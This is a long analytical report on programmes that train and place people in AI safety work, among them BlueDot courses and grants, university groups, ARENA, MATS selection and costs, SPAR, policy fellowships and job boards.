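BlueDot therefore began bringing small groups together in person. In an early trial, described in BlueDot Impact's *A BlueDot incubator v1*, seven people spent five days in BlueDot's office studying threats and developing project ideas. The goal was to produce at least one pair of co-founders. A week later BlueDot still wasn't sure whether it had met that goal, though participants had written six proposals on subjects such as data-centre security.

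BlueDot Impact ran a broader programme, *Context Week*, from 31 August to 3 September 2026 at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley. Of the 24 people who attended, some were exploring AI safety and others already worked in it. They read primary sources, argued for positions the organisers assigned, and compared strategies for dealing with advanced AI. They also drafted memos about their career options and discussed them with practitioners. BlueDot calls the week an experiment that has concluded.

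BlueDot Impact published its current strategy, *What we're building at BlueDot: The most important problems still need owners*, on 12 September 2026. It now advises people entering the field to start from a problem they want to solve rather than from current job openings. This is quite a change for an organisation that began by teaching the basics. An online course can explain a problem well but is probably a poor way to find a co-founder, because people rarely agree to start an organisation with someone they have met on five video calls. BlueDot will need to follow the 24 participants for a year or two to learn whether four days in Berkeley works much better.

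### Student groups and the people who run them

Many student groups start with a few people reading papers together, and they don't have to write their own course. BlueDot Impact's *Running versions of our courses* (2026) lets anyone use its readings, exercises, discussion documents and facilitator training without asking permission, provided they credit BlueDot and don't present the result as a BlueDot course. A group can set the reading in advance, book a room and hold a discussion every week. BlueDot sometimes pays for a venue, snacks or a stipend. It asks organisers to report how many people finished and whether anyone stood out, so these groups can also help it find promising people.

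A campus group has an advantage over an online course because its members see each other every week and can persuade their friends to come along. Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, describe university groups as among the most reliable producers of AI safety talent. They cite a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which involvement in a university group was the most common influence on respondents' careers. Because the survey covered people already in the field, it can't show how many group members lost interest. Groups also attract students who were already curious, some of whom would have entered the field anyway.

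Student groups are fragile because their organisers graduate. 80,000 Hours says that a good group can drastically increase the number of students who enter the field, but that groups easily fall apart without strong organisers. Student organisers can achieve a lot, as they did with MATS, which started as a part-time project run by Stanford students. An adviser or funder far from campus can't do much if the only committed organiser leaves and nobody has prepared a successor.

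Kairos mentors and funds student organisers. It started with the Fieldbuilder Support Program, which paired organisers at over 35 universities with experienced mentors for three weeks or more. Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy ran a separate fellowship that funded student organisers. In July 2025 Kairos replaced both with Pathfinder, so that students could get funding and mentoring from the same programme.

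Open Philanthropy had wanted for some time to move its small grant programmes elsewhere. It thought Kairos had a strong team and a good record with student groups, and stressed that it still considered student organising extremely impactful. The handover seems sensible, because a funder that gives away tens of millions of dollars at a time is badly placed to judge whether a new group needs more money for food, and organisers now have fewer forms to fill in.

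Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship* lasts a semester. In the 2025 round, Kairos asked mentors to hold three weekly hour-long calls with each organiser, then meet monthly or every two months. Mentors normally need at least a year's experience of running a group. They also have a half-hour call with Kairos roughly once a month, which gives Kairos some warning if a group is in difficulty. The fellowship also funds expenses such as speakers, food and computing, and graduate students can apply for a stipend. A 2025 listing also offered grants without mentoring for organisers who only needed money.

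Pathfinder could grow quickly because each extra organiser takes only a few hours of a mentor's time. Kairos built its early strategy around programmes like this, which can add participants with few extra resources. This works only if former organisers are willing to mentor and new organisers apply. Chin and Rodskog say that dozens of top universities could sustain a group but don't have one. In July 2026 they launched the AI Safety Seeding Initiative with Kairos to find potential founders at those universities, help them through the first stages and prepare them to apply to Pathfinder.

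According to 80,000 Hours, most Pathfinder participants have so far pursued research roles, although their experience would suit them to fieldbuilding. They presumably decided that research is more important or more interesting, and in individual cases they may be right. But if most of the organisers a programme trains go into research, it has to keep finding new ones and has fewer experienced people to draw on as mentors.

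### ARENA

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is for people who have largely decided they want to do technical work. It runs full-time and in person for four or five weeks at the LISA workspace in London. It aims to give participants the machine-learning skills, community and confidence to contribute directly to technical AI safety.

In the round that began in May 2026, ARENA gave each week its own subject:

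- The first week, which was optional, covered the fundamentals of neural networks.
- Participants then studied transformers, the design behind modern language models, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations inside a model produce its behaviour.
- The third week was on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.
- In the fourth, participants learned to build evaluations, tests of what a language model can or will do.
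- They spent the last week on a project of their own.

ARENA's curriculum changes quickly. Its founder, Callum McDougall, recently wrote a new chapter on alignment science. Other additions cover newer ways of reading a model's internal activity, as well as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the model's answers to tasks such as mathematics problems. The six-week second round taught training at scale and had no week on evaluations. Bootcamps need to update their syllabuses to prepare people for the research that organisations are hiring for.

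ARENA applicants have to plan well ahead, since applications for the round that started on 25 May closed on 8 March. They also have to come to London, but ARENA provides food and accommodation and reimburses travel. It says it aims to recruit high-quality participants, and its optional week of fundamentals isn't enough to teach someone to program, so anyone who struggles with Python would do better to learn it first.

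ARENA's autumn 2025 bootcamp had 27 participants, who rated their enjoyment at 8.9 out of 10 on average. The next round, in January 2026, had 29, who rated it 9.7, and ARENA described that round as arguably the most successful of its 2025 grant period. ARENA judges itself by whether it finds good people, teaches them, connects them to the field and speeds up their careers. The enjoyment scores don't measure any of these. They suggest that participants would recommend the bootcamp to friends, which helps ARENA find good people, but a stronger test would be what participants can build at the end that they couldn't at the start.

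### Cost, completion and depth

BlueDot's grants allow a rough estimate of what its courses cost. The 2024 grant came to about $2.5 million a year, or a little over $900 for each of BlueDot's 2,700 participants a year. The larger grant provides about $8.5 million a year, or around $3,200 each, but BlueDot now spends money on much besides courses, so the lower figure is probably closer. An extra participant costs less still, because BlueDot has already paid for the curriculum and software.

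Student groups are cheaper, mainly because organisers work for little or no pay. BlueDot Impact paid $4,200 in facilitator stipends so that a group in Buenos Aires could run the Project Sprint. If 15 people took part, the stipends came to $280 per participant. Groups that rely on volunteers and a free university room would cost less.

ARENA must cost several times as much as either. If food and a room in London cost £150 a day, ARENA would spend about £5,000 a person over thirty-three days, before paying for teaching, desks or travel. The engineer also has to take a month or more off work. If she earns £80,000 a year and takes all five weeks as unpaid leave, she gives up £7,700 before tax.

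For that money she gets 160 hours of practice (four weeks at 40 hours a week), twice as long as AGI Strategy, Technical AI Safety and the Project Sprint combined. She spends those hours on machine learning, while a BlueDot participant spends most of a course reading and arguing. Both are useful, but a research team hiring an engineer will care more about whether she can run an experiment than whether she can compare five layers of defence.

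Completion rates are harder to compare. BlueDot's figure of 10,000 counts people who have "taken" its courses, which could include some who stopped partway. Strahle's rule about rescheduling keeps discussions lively, but a busy participant who reschedules twice might drop out. The five-day version should help people finish, since it leaves less time for work or illness to interfere. People who have travelled to London and moved into shared accommodation probably leave only for a serious reason. A student group can lose half its members because of exams without anyone recording it.

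The formats also differ in whom they can reach. ARENA ran three rounds between September 2025 and June 2026, so it trains perhaps 85 people a year, all of them able to leave home for a month. BlueDot reaches about thirty times as many, including parents, people with jobs and people far from any AI safety organisation. Student groups reach people who have never looked for a course, but only at universities that have one of these groups.

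Other bootcamps fall somewhere in between. ML4Good (2026) runs camps of about nine days for around 20 people, with separate technical and governance tracks, and participants normally pay for their own travel. TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, lasts 14 weeks but is part-time. TARA's *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline* explains that many skilled engineers can't put their careers on hold or leave their families for months. The engineer should seriously consider TARA if it runs near her.

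### Whom to let in

The case for admitting only a few applicants, rather than nearly everyone, is strongest when places are expensive. If ARENA spends thousands of pounds on someone who turns out to dislike programming, it has wasted the money and kept out someone who would have used the place well. Discussion groups have a milder version of this problem. An extra seat costs little, but in a group of eight, one person who hasn't done the reading takes up the time of the seven others and the facilitator.

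On the other hand, nobody can predict very well who will be good at this work. BlueDot says that some of its most impactful participants have been teachers, policymakers and community leaders, and an early CV filter might have removed several of them. It encourages people who are unsure to apply, though it rejects over half of applicants.

Selection criteria can also reinforce one another. BlueDot favours applicants who already go to events and talk to people in the field. ML4Good looks for people who have taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course or a student group's events. The Seeding Initiative looks for founders at strong universities. Each criterion is reasonable, but someone in a city with no events and no student group could fail all three for that reason, and each programme would see only that she had done less than other applicants.

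BlueDot compromises by selecting people for its groups but leaving its materials open. In the summer of 2026 Dillan, who has a non-technical background and no affiliation with BlueDot, used them to run two groups that met on Zoom for an hour a day over five days (*Reading group for BlueDot AGI Strategy curriculum*). A rejected applicant could join or start a group like his and would miss BlueDot's facilitator and contacts but very little of the content. A wrong rejection therefore does much less harm than it would at ARENA, where applicants are mostly hoping for the full-time practice and the other participants.

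BlueDot's selection method may not keep working, though. It relies on applicants showing effort and clear thinking in writing, and a chatbot can now turn a three-word answer into a specific, well-organised plan in seconds. A short call or small exercise would be harder to fake, but staff would have to spend time on every applicant, and these courses reach so many people because adding one more takes little extra work.

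## Mentored fellowships in research, policy and journalism

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) gives each fellow ten to twelve weeks with a mentor, plus a stipend, housing, food, travel and a computing budget. Because each place is so expensive, MATS can justify spending staff time on selection. Besides reviewing written applications, it sets timed tests, contacts referees and often has mentors interview the people they might supervise.

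### How MATS chooses its mentors

MATS chooses its mentors before its fellows. Fellows apply to a stream, made up of one or more mentors with a shared research agenda, so the choice of mentors largely determines what the fellows work on.

More researchers want to mentor than MATS can support. For the Winter 2024–25 programme, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to have 80 places, according to Daniel Filan's *MATS mentor selection*. MATS recruited 12 advisers from safety nonprofits, AI companies' safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmakers to score applicants out of ten, mostly in their own areas of expertise, and recommend how many fellows each applicant should have. At least three advisers reviewed every application except one that came in late. MATS generally accepted anyone who averaged 7 or more, and chose some people who scored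 between 5 and 7 to broaden the cohort's range of research. Interpretability researchers fared worse than average, while people working on evaluations or on the oversight and control of AI systems fared better.

Filan calls this a "chain of trust", in which MATS chooses advisers, advisers choose mentors, mentors choose fellows, and fellows often choose their projects. One commenter objected that outsiders couldn't check the advisers, because MATS had described them only by field and type of employer. MATS had kept them anonymous so they would feel free to be honest about colleagues, but later published some of the names. That seems a reasonable compromise. In a field this small, the advisers will know many of the people they score, and funders should be able to see who at least some of the advisers are.

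MATS now selects mentors three or four times a year. Its job advertisement, *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026), is for someone to run the process using a selection committee, outside advisers, and records of how earlier fellows rated their mentors and what those fellows went on to do. The manager will also propose how many fellows each research area should get, subject to approval from MATS's leadership. MATS compares the job to grantmaking. This is apt because MATS takes about 300 fellows a year into a field of a few thousand people, so giving 40 more places to one research area could noticeably change what the field works on.

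### Applications, tests and matching

To join the MATS Winter 2027 programme, which starts on 19 January, the software engineer had to apply by 6 September. She could apply to several of the seven tracks: empirical research, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and founding and fieldbuilding. The first stage took a few hours and included two long answers, some track-specific questions, and a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. She also had to name two referees.

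On the empirical track, applicants next took one or two assessments of technical skill and research taste, which is the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing. These included a coding test of three to five hours. Applicants who did well enough could then apply to particular streams. In October and early November, mentors read the applications, and many held interviews or set their own tasks. Mentors ranked applicants, applicants ranked streams, and MATS used both rankings to decide on offers.

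The latest full set of admissions figures, for summer 2026, comes from *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis that appears to be MATS's own work.

| Stage, Summer 2026 | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Progressed with at least one stream, for example to an interview or work test | 519 | 23.6% |
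| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The other 63 people whom mentors ranked went on a waiting list. Of the 126 successful applicants, 107 had listed the empirical track, which involves experiments on AI models, as one of their choices.

That summer MATS used a language model to do the first screen and then grade the remaining applications against a set of criteria. On the empirical track, research skills made up half of the total score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS also reduced the research score by 15% for experience in an adjacent area and by 40% for experience in a distant one. If the engineer had earned 8 out of 10 for research in a distant field, MATS would have counted it as 4.8, and her total would have been 1.6 points lower than that of an equally skilled applicant with directly relevant experience.

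A discount like this makes sense for a three-month programme, which has little time to retrain anyone. It also works against people from other fields, whom MATS wants to attract. In its advertisement for Winter 2027, MATS said it looks for talent that traditional routes might overlook and welcomes technical researchers who have never worked on machine learning.

MATS forbids applicants to use language models for any part of the application unless a particular task allows it, and it monitors for breaches. Answers written by a chatbot would be as uninformative here as in a BlueDot application, though the ban may seem a bit unfair because MATS has used a language model for grading.

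### How well the selection works

In a companion analysis of its last five cohorts, also unsigned, MATS (2026) compared what it knew about applicants with how mentors later rated them as fellows. Scores on CodeSignal, a standard coding test, predicted fairly well who would be admitted. Among those admitted, however, the scores had roughly no correlation with mentors' ratings in three separate cohorts. The recommendation was that MATS drop the test or give it less weight.

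Coding ability may still matter. MATS has ratings only for people it admitted, and anyone admitted with a poor coding score was presumably impressive in some other way. The coding test might have looked much more useful if MATS had also admitted some people who were weak at everything.

The rest of the application didn't predict mentors' ratings well either. All the information in applications together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts for which MATS reports a figure. The ratings are also a rough measure. Mentors scored fellows on four dimensions, but a mentor who gave a fellow a high score on one tended to give high scores on all four, so the scores mostly reflect a single overall impression.

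The average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, even as MATS changed how it reviewed applications. According to the analysis, better selection alone is unlikely to produce much better fellows, and the quality of the applicants matters more. If so, MATS depends heavily on the courses and student groups that prepare its applicants.

A rejection from MATS would be fairly weak evidence that the engineer can't do research, so she should probably apply again. Returning applicants do better than first-timers, mostly because more of them get through the early stages, and MATS says it routinely accepts people who have applied many times.

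### The research phase and its cost

On its *Summer 2026* page, MATS announced its largest cohort up to that point, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. It then ran its first autumn programme. If the winter and summer programmes each take 120 people, as MATS planned, a total of 300 a year leaves about 60 for the autumn.

MATS fellows work 40 hours a week, mostly in Berkeley, with a smaller group in London. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, they should expect at least an hour a week with their mentor and more frequent written contact. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS staff member who helps them plan and get past obstacles. This help matters because many mentors have little time. One biosecurity mentor offers two half-hour meetings a week and warns that he won't debug code.

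Mentors differ in how much they decide in advance:

- In the stream run by Anthropic researchers, mentors pitch projects at the start. Fellows spend about a week trying some out, state their preferences and begin their assigned project in the second week.
- In a cybersecurity stream, the mentors set the direction and fellows choose how to carry it out.
- Erwan of BlueDot gives founders and fieldbuilders one to two weeks to work out what to do. A founder should finish with a strategy good enough to recruit a team and raise money.

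Fellows traditionally submit a research plan halfway through and present their results at a symposium at the end. In a ten-week programme, someone who spends two weeks choosing a project and one preparing the presentation has seven weeks for the work, which is enough for a well-defined experiment but probably too little for a new line of research.

MATS raised its monthly stipend from $5,000 for the autumn to $6,400 for Winter 2027, or $19,200 over the twelve weeks (MATS, 2026). Winter fellows also have a computing budget of up to $8,000 a month in non-technical streams and $16,000 in technical ones.

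When Kidd was raising money for the 2026 programmes, he put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800, which by the estimate given earlier would pay for about 45 people to take a BlueDot course. Kidd's figure is now too low. The winter stipend and the smaller computing budget come to $43,200, or $67,200 with the larger budget, and neither sum includes housing or food. Some fellows won't use all their computing budget, so the true cost could be somewhat lower than these sums suggest. The cost of one more fellow normally leaves out things MATS would have to pay for anyway, such as its leadership, so dividing MATS's whole budget by its number of fellows would give a higher figure.

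### The extension and the job search

About two weeks after the main programme, some fellows start an extension of six to twelve months. They can work from Berkeley, London or home, and keep their mentor. Around 80% of those who apply for an extension get one. MATS pays winter fellows $7,680 a month during the extension, so six months costs about $46,000 in stipends per fellow, more than Kidd's figure for the whole main programme.

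The extension gives fellows time to finish work that employers can examine. Fellows in the Anthropic stream often receive funding to complete their project after the main programme, which usually leads to a paper with them as first or joint first author. MATS says that people from this stream often end up at Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI. In these cases part of the job search is already done, because a future colleague has spent months watching the fellow work.

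Other fellows have to apply for jobs in the usual way, with a paper or report and a reference from their mentor. MATS says 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in the field, although some of them would have entered it without the programme.

### SPAR and Astra

The engineer can't go to MATS without leaving her job, at least for a few months. SPAR is remote and part-time, so she could join a project from home in the evenings. SPAR doesn't pay for housing and generally hasn't paid participants a stipend, so each place must cost a small fraction of what a place at MATS does.

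SPAR can therefore be much bigger. Its current round has well over 500 mentees, more than four times as many as MATS's summer cohort. It will accept at least 8% of its 6,000 applicants, compared with 5.7% at MATS. That isn't a huge difference, given how much less SPAR asks people to give up.

But the mentor sees less of each person. A participant who works ten hours a week for twelve weeks puts in 120 hours, compared with 480 at MATS. A mentor can still notice who has good ideas and who does what they promised. It's harder to tell how someone would cope with a difficult problem full-time, and a future employer will probably give the mentor's reference less weight. For the engineer, SPAR's main advantage may be that she can find out whether she dislikes research before she leaves her job.

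Constellation's Astra Fellowship is closer to MATS. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what is known about the field's hiring needs, describes its author's six months of full-time work with a mentor in the San Francisco Bay Area, as part of Astra's fieldbuilding track. The author had previously organised effective altruism groups and couldn't imagine becoming an AI safety fieldbuilder from outside the field without a similar opportunity. This is one person's experience, but it fits with how much fieldbuilders need to know about organisations and people, which is hard to learn from reading.

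Astra lasts six months, about twice as long as the main MATS programme, so a mentor can watch a fellow recover from a failed project and start another. MATS fellows who get an extension have even longer, but they have to apply for it partway through. Kidd says that former MATS staff helped relaunch Astra, which may explain some of the similarity between the two programmes. Their admissions criteria can still differ, so it makes sense to apply to both.

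### Policy fellowships

Fellows at MATS can do much the same machine-learning project in Berkeley or London. Location matters much more in policy work. People who want to influence American policy will usually need to spend a lot of time in Washington, and those who work on EU policy will probably have to live in Brussels. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that some government jobs also require citizenship, a security clearance, or a degree in law or policy. Policy fellowships may therefore be unable to place some excellent applicants.

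GovAI runs the best-documented policy programme. Its fellows carry out a supervised research project of their choice, attend seminars, and meet researchers and officials. In 2025 GovAI ran two cohorts in London and its first in Washington. The director's introduction to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a record total of 74 fellows, but the chapter on talent programmes gives 81. GovAI doesn't explain the difference. It plans to have around 100 fellows in 2026 and calls this an increase of nearly 25%, which fits the higher number.

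GovAI received 9,700 applications in 2024 and 18,000 in 2025. If all of these were for the fellowship, it accepted fewer than one applicant in 200, though the total may include its other programmes. About 60% of fellows are in a longer-term AI governance role a year after the fellowship. Most of the rest are in graduate school, temporary jobs or other fields, including other parts of AI safety.

A research project isn't enough to prepare someone for government. Employers interviewed by MATS described governance candidates with strong technical skills who didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make policy. People learn much of this on the job, and the employers thought that placing fellows in a congressional office, agency or think tank was far more valuable than having them complete a policy project in isolation. This view is plausible,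 but it comes from only a handful of people, as MATS held fewer interviews about governance than about technical work.

The fellowships differ most in how close they bring people to government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places its fellows in American government offices and think tanks, so they learn how the institution works while working there. The fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, resembles GovAI's more than Horizon's. GovAI also offers one-year Research Scholar positions, and had 15 scholars in 2025. GovAI has lent some of its staff to the British technology department and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation.

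Horizon is probably the better choice for an American who wants to work for a Senate committee, if she is eligible. Someone who isn't sure which policies she believes in would get more from three months of research at GovAI or IAPS. For a British engineer who wants to work at the UK AI Security Institute, GovAI's London fellowship would be a good choice, since some of its 2025 fellows went there.

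GovAI is also expanding beyond research. It planned to try an Applied Track in summer 2026 for people with experience in communications, advocacy, events, operations, fundraising or management. Participants would spend three months in its offices, working on a practical project while learning about AI governance. GovAI says it is responding to rising demand for such staff. The idea seems good, because an experienced events manager mainly lacks knowledge of the field and contacts in it, and may gain enough of both in three months.

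GovAI runs a remote, part-time Policy Program lasting twelve weeks, which 16 people completed in 2025. It planned to open a round in autumn 2026 to staff from Congress, the executive branch and think tanks. Teaching these people about AI may be quicker than teaching an AI researcher how Washington works. They already live there, and those in government have already met its citizenship and clearance requirements.

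### Tarbell's journalism fellowship

Journalism doesn't fit this pattern very well. A Tarbell fellow's newsroom editor does much of what a research mentor does elsewhere, questioning story ideas, demanding better evidence and deciding whether an article is good enough to publish. Anyone can read the fellow's articles, so the next employer relies less on a private reference than a research team would when hiring.

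Fieldbuilders also have to accept much less control over journalism fellows than over research fellows. A MATS mentor can reasonably steer a fellow towards the research the mentor thinks is most important. If Tarbell or its donors steered a reporter towards a conclusion about AI risk, they would damage the newsroom's credibility and their own. A fellow may decide that the most important story of the year is about the failings of an AI safety organisation, and donors should fund journalism only if they would be happy to pay for that story.

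Success also means something different for Tarbell than for MATS. A Tarbell fellow who becomes an AI reporter at a national newspaper has achieved the programme's aim, but wouldn't be counted as working on AI safety. A funder who compared the two programmes by the share of alumni in AI safety jobs would therefore wrongly see Tarbell as a failure.

### Thousands of fellows, low acceptance rates and unfilled places

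*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. It reports that many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and that many have unfilled places. It identifies roughly 15 to 20 policy and governance fellowships, gives a guess in the mid-hundreds for their total number of fellows each year, and says that at least a few of them also had unfilled places. The figures come from the author's own research, which was unpublished at the time, so others couldn't check the list of programmes or the method.

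The number of fellows is large for a field with somewhere between 1,100 and 3,000 full-time workers. Some fellows take part in two programmes in a year, so there may be fewer people than completions. Even so, the field would have to grow extremely quickly to give most of them a job.

Many people get places even though few applications succeed, largely because people apply to several programmes. If there are 2,250 places and 3% of applications succeed, the programmes receive 75,000 applications. If each person sends five, 15,000 people apply and 15% of them get a place, assuming nobody gets two. Five is a guess, but anyone serious about moving into the field has good reason to send more than one.

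The large programmes also seem to accept a bigger share of applicants than the small ones. MATS and SPAR both accepted well over 3% of applicants in their latest known rounds. A year of MATS and one round of SPAR together provide over 800 places, which would be at least a third of the total if the estimate includes SPAR. So even if many programmes accept under 3% of applicants, a large share of fellows can come from programmes that accept 3% or more.

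A programme with thousands of applicants can still have unfilled places, because a place usually belongs to a particular mentor. A biosecurity mentor with one place left has little use for even a brilliant interpretability researcher, and he may prefer to leave the place empty rather than spend an hour a week on someone he doubts. At MATS in the summer of 2026, 804 applicants reached mentor review, and 615 of them weren't ranked by any stream. MATS still had a waiting list, so it had enough acceptable applicants, but a smaller programme with the same standards could easily have run short. Places may also go unfilled when strong applicants get several offers and turn some down after other candidates have made different plans.

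Programmes probably leave some places empty by mistake. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that reviewers with thousands of applications have very little time for each, and that even the best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately well. The weak link between MATS's applications and its mentors' ratings is consistent with this. Rejected applicants may not currently know whether they ranked 190th or 1,900th. Programmes could reduce the harm from these mistakes with little effort by telling people who met the standard but missed out that they had come close, and by naming other fellowships that are open.

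### Why employers rely on a mentor's reference

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about whom they wanted to hire and why hiring them was difficult. MATS chose the organisations and has an interest in hearing that fellowships matter, but the interviewees' explanation is still convincing because it starts from a problem the employers themselves have.

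A senior researcher can supervise only a few junior people well. Someone who needs constant help takes time away from her own work and from everyone else she manages. She looks for people who can work with little supervision, but they are hard to identify from an application. A degree shows that someone can pass courses, and a paper with six authors doesn't show who had the idea or who fixed the experiment when it broke. Teichman's interviewees said they learned more from a candidate's direct work with a trusted colleague than from credentials, interviews or even publications.

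The reference has to come from someone whose standards the employer knows. One complaint in the interviews was that "every professor says their students are brilliant". An experienced mentor can be more precise. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has worked with about 60 MATS fellows, according to MATS, so a hiring manager would learn a lot if he ranked someone among the best five. A first-time mentor, however honest, would have nobody to compare the fellow with.

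The interviewees suggested that every fellow leave with a standard evaluation of research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would help fellows whose mentors aren't well known or write vague letters. But the mentors in MATS's own data gave each fellow similar scores on every dimension, so an employer might learn little more from four scores than from one. It might be better to ask mentors what the fellow did when the first experiment failed, or how often they had to tell the fellow what to do next.

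Employers also wanted to observe candidates for longer. Some said that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision. A mentor may choose the project and check progress every week, so it can be unclear whose judgement led to a good result. The difference becomes clearer when the fellow has exhausted the original idea and has to find the next one, which may not happen until the fifth or sixth month.

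Yet some organisations also asked for work trials of only four weeks, a request MATS itself calls paradoxical. But the two formats test different abilities. In four weeks, an employer can find out whether someone communicates well, learns the team's tools and gets things done in that particular organisation, but not whether she will choose good research problems over several years. Interviewees also thought the shorter trials would let them screen four to five times as many people, though with less research output. Only three four-week trials fit into the time of one twelve-week fellowship, so they must also have expected to spend less effort on each person.

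An organisation could use both methods, giving many candidates a month's trial and the few who do best a longer project. MATS already provides something like the longer project through its extension. About 80% of those who apply for an extension get one, so receiving it doesn't distinguish a fellow much from the others, but her mentor can say much more about her by the end of it.

The engineer can't easily take four weeks off for a trial with each employer that might want her, and the people who can are likely to be students or already between jobs. Paying for trials would help with lost income, but she would still risk leaving a permanent job for one that may not exist. A part-time project with someone the employer trusts would give weaker evidence than a trial, but she could do it without resigning.

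Fellowships are also a poor test for some jobs. At the leading AI companies, the people who put safety methods into products have to make a model safer without making it worse at coding or following instructions. MATS found that the companies mostly fill these roles with their own engineers, who already know the systems. A fellow who has spent three months on a small research codebase has had little chance to show she could do this work. The interviewees suggested having fellows work on a large shared codebase, which would at least let mentors see how they handle other people's code.

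## Jobs, career grants, workspaces and new organisations

### Job boards and headhunters

AISafety.com takes its job listings from the 80,000 Hours job board. Staff at 80,000 Hours regularly check a list of employers' vacancy pages and take suggestions from experts, colleagues and the public. They normally spend less than a minute on a vacancy if they already know the employer and the type of role. They look longer at unfamiliar vacancies and sometimes ask someone who knows the area.

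80,000 Hours lists a role on its job board if the role could help someone work on a problem it considers pressing, or gain the skills and contacts to do so later. Many junior roles are listed mainly for the skills and contacts. 80,000 Hours endorses the role, not the employer, so it may list a job at an organisation whose overall mission it doubts. A listing is a reason to look into a job, but a job's absence is only weak evidence against it. 80,000 Hours says the board probably under-represents new organisations, large employers with too many vacancies to review, and jobs outside the United States and Britain.

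How she sorts the board also affects which roles she sees. Two of its orderings combine the staff's rating of a role with the role's age. After ten working days, a role's score falls to about a sixty-third of its first-day value in "Recent Ranked" and about a thirteenth in "Ranked". If she looks only once a month, "Ranked" suits her better, because "Recent Ranked" will mostly show her roles posted that week.

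Employers seem to find the board useful. 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organisations around the end of 2025 and found about 181 new placements that it attributes to the board. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, people who came through the board made up about 21% of top candidates. 80,000 Hours also counts fellowships, contract work and volunteering as placements, so some of the 181 may not have been jobs. The median employer rated the board 8 out of 10 as a source of applications, the same as in 2024, but the board now also sends employers more weak candidates.

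A job board is little help to an employer whose ideal candidate isn't looking for a job. 80,000 Hours restarted its headhunting service after 2022, at one point calling it "sourcing", to find such people. A hiring manager explains what the role needs, an AI system searches a database of over 16,000 people, and a human headhunter narrows down the results (De Santis, 2026, *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting*). According to 80,000 Hours' *Headhunting Associate / Specialist*, the headhunter uses the manager's feedback to improve the list and typically works on five or more searches a week.

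In one recent quarter the team ran 187 searches for 79 organisations. Hiring managers contacted candidates more than 2,000 times, roughly three times the usual number and about 11 times per search. The service has helped place more than 40 people since 2025, which is few compared with 2,000 contacts in one quarter, although some of the latest contacts may still lead to jobs. The number of contacts is a poor measure of how well the service works, because a manager can send a message in two minutes.

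At the end of 2025, 80,000 Hours moved effort from fully automated searches to searches led by a person with AI assistance, because it thought a few excellent searches on behalf of top organisations were worth more than many good ones. But a headhunter can only choose from the people in the database, and De Santis says that roughly half of those eventually hired for the roles 80,000 Hours worked on were never in it. 80,000 Hours wants to hire someone to improve the database, partly through partnerships with fellowships. Kairos is collecting similar information for Talent Commons, so sharing records, with candidates' consent, might help both.

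### Grants for people changing career

People who aren't ready for a job yet may need money to live on while they do the work that would get them one. BlueDot Impact has awarded $12.6 million in grants, and the four types it listed in November 2026 account for about $11.9 million of that. The averages below are calculated from BlueDot's totals.

| Grant | Size | Awarded so far | Average | Time to decision |
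|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | Up to $20,000 | $4.3M in about 1,360 grants | $3,200 | About 5 days |
| Career transition | $20,000–$200,000 | $5.3M in 84 grants | $63,000 | About 2 weeks |
| Media | $20,000–$200,000 | $803,000 in 11 grants | $73,000 | About 4 weeks |
| Seed | $20,000–$200,000 | $1.5M in 19 grants | $79,000 | About 4 weeks |

The average BlueDot *Career Transition Grant* would cover about eight months of the stipend for a MATS extension. The grants are for people who will work full-time on changing careers, so the engineer couldn't keep her job, even part-time. She needs evidence that she has already started, such as research, writing or technical work, but she doesn't need a fixed career plan or a BlueDot course. The application takes about 45 minutes. If it looks promising, BlueDot may review a work sample, contact a referee or interview her.

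Once she has the money, she sends brief weekly updates on what she has produced and learned, and has regular calls with someone at BlueDot about whether to change the plan. If she finds a full-time job partway through the grant, she returns the unspent money. BlueDot generally won't pay for a master's degree or PhD, because it thinks there are usually more direct routes into the work.

She can collect the evidence with a smaller grant first. BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* can pay for computing, travel, events or her time, and the form takes about 15 minutes. She has a better chance if she has taken or facilitated a BlueDot course, or is active in the field. BlueDot's *We've given out USD50,000 in rapid grants* reports 77 grants worth just over $50,000 in total, mostly for computing and typically a few hundred dollars each. The average grant is now about five times as large.

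BlueDot risks little by deciding quickly on a $3,000 grant, because a wasted one costs less than a few days of expert review. Deciding that quickly is riskier when the grant is $63,000 and the recipient resigns to take it. The regular calls should help BlueDot notice when a plan is failing, but by then the recipient has already left her job. BlueDot also can't send money to some countries, including India and China, which excludes many engineers however good their applications are.

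Coefficient Giving also funds individuals and aims to review their proposals within six weeks, sometimes faster if they need an early answer. In May 2026 it announced that it would assess applications jointly with BlueDot for several weeks, while still making the final decisions itself. Joint assessment saves both teams work, but an applicant whom BlueDot misjudges may lose her chance with both funders.

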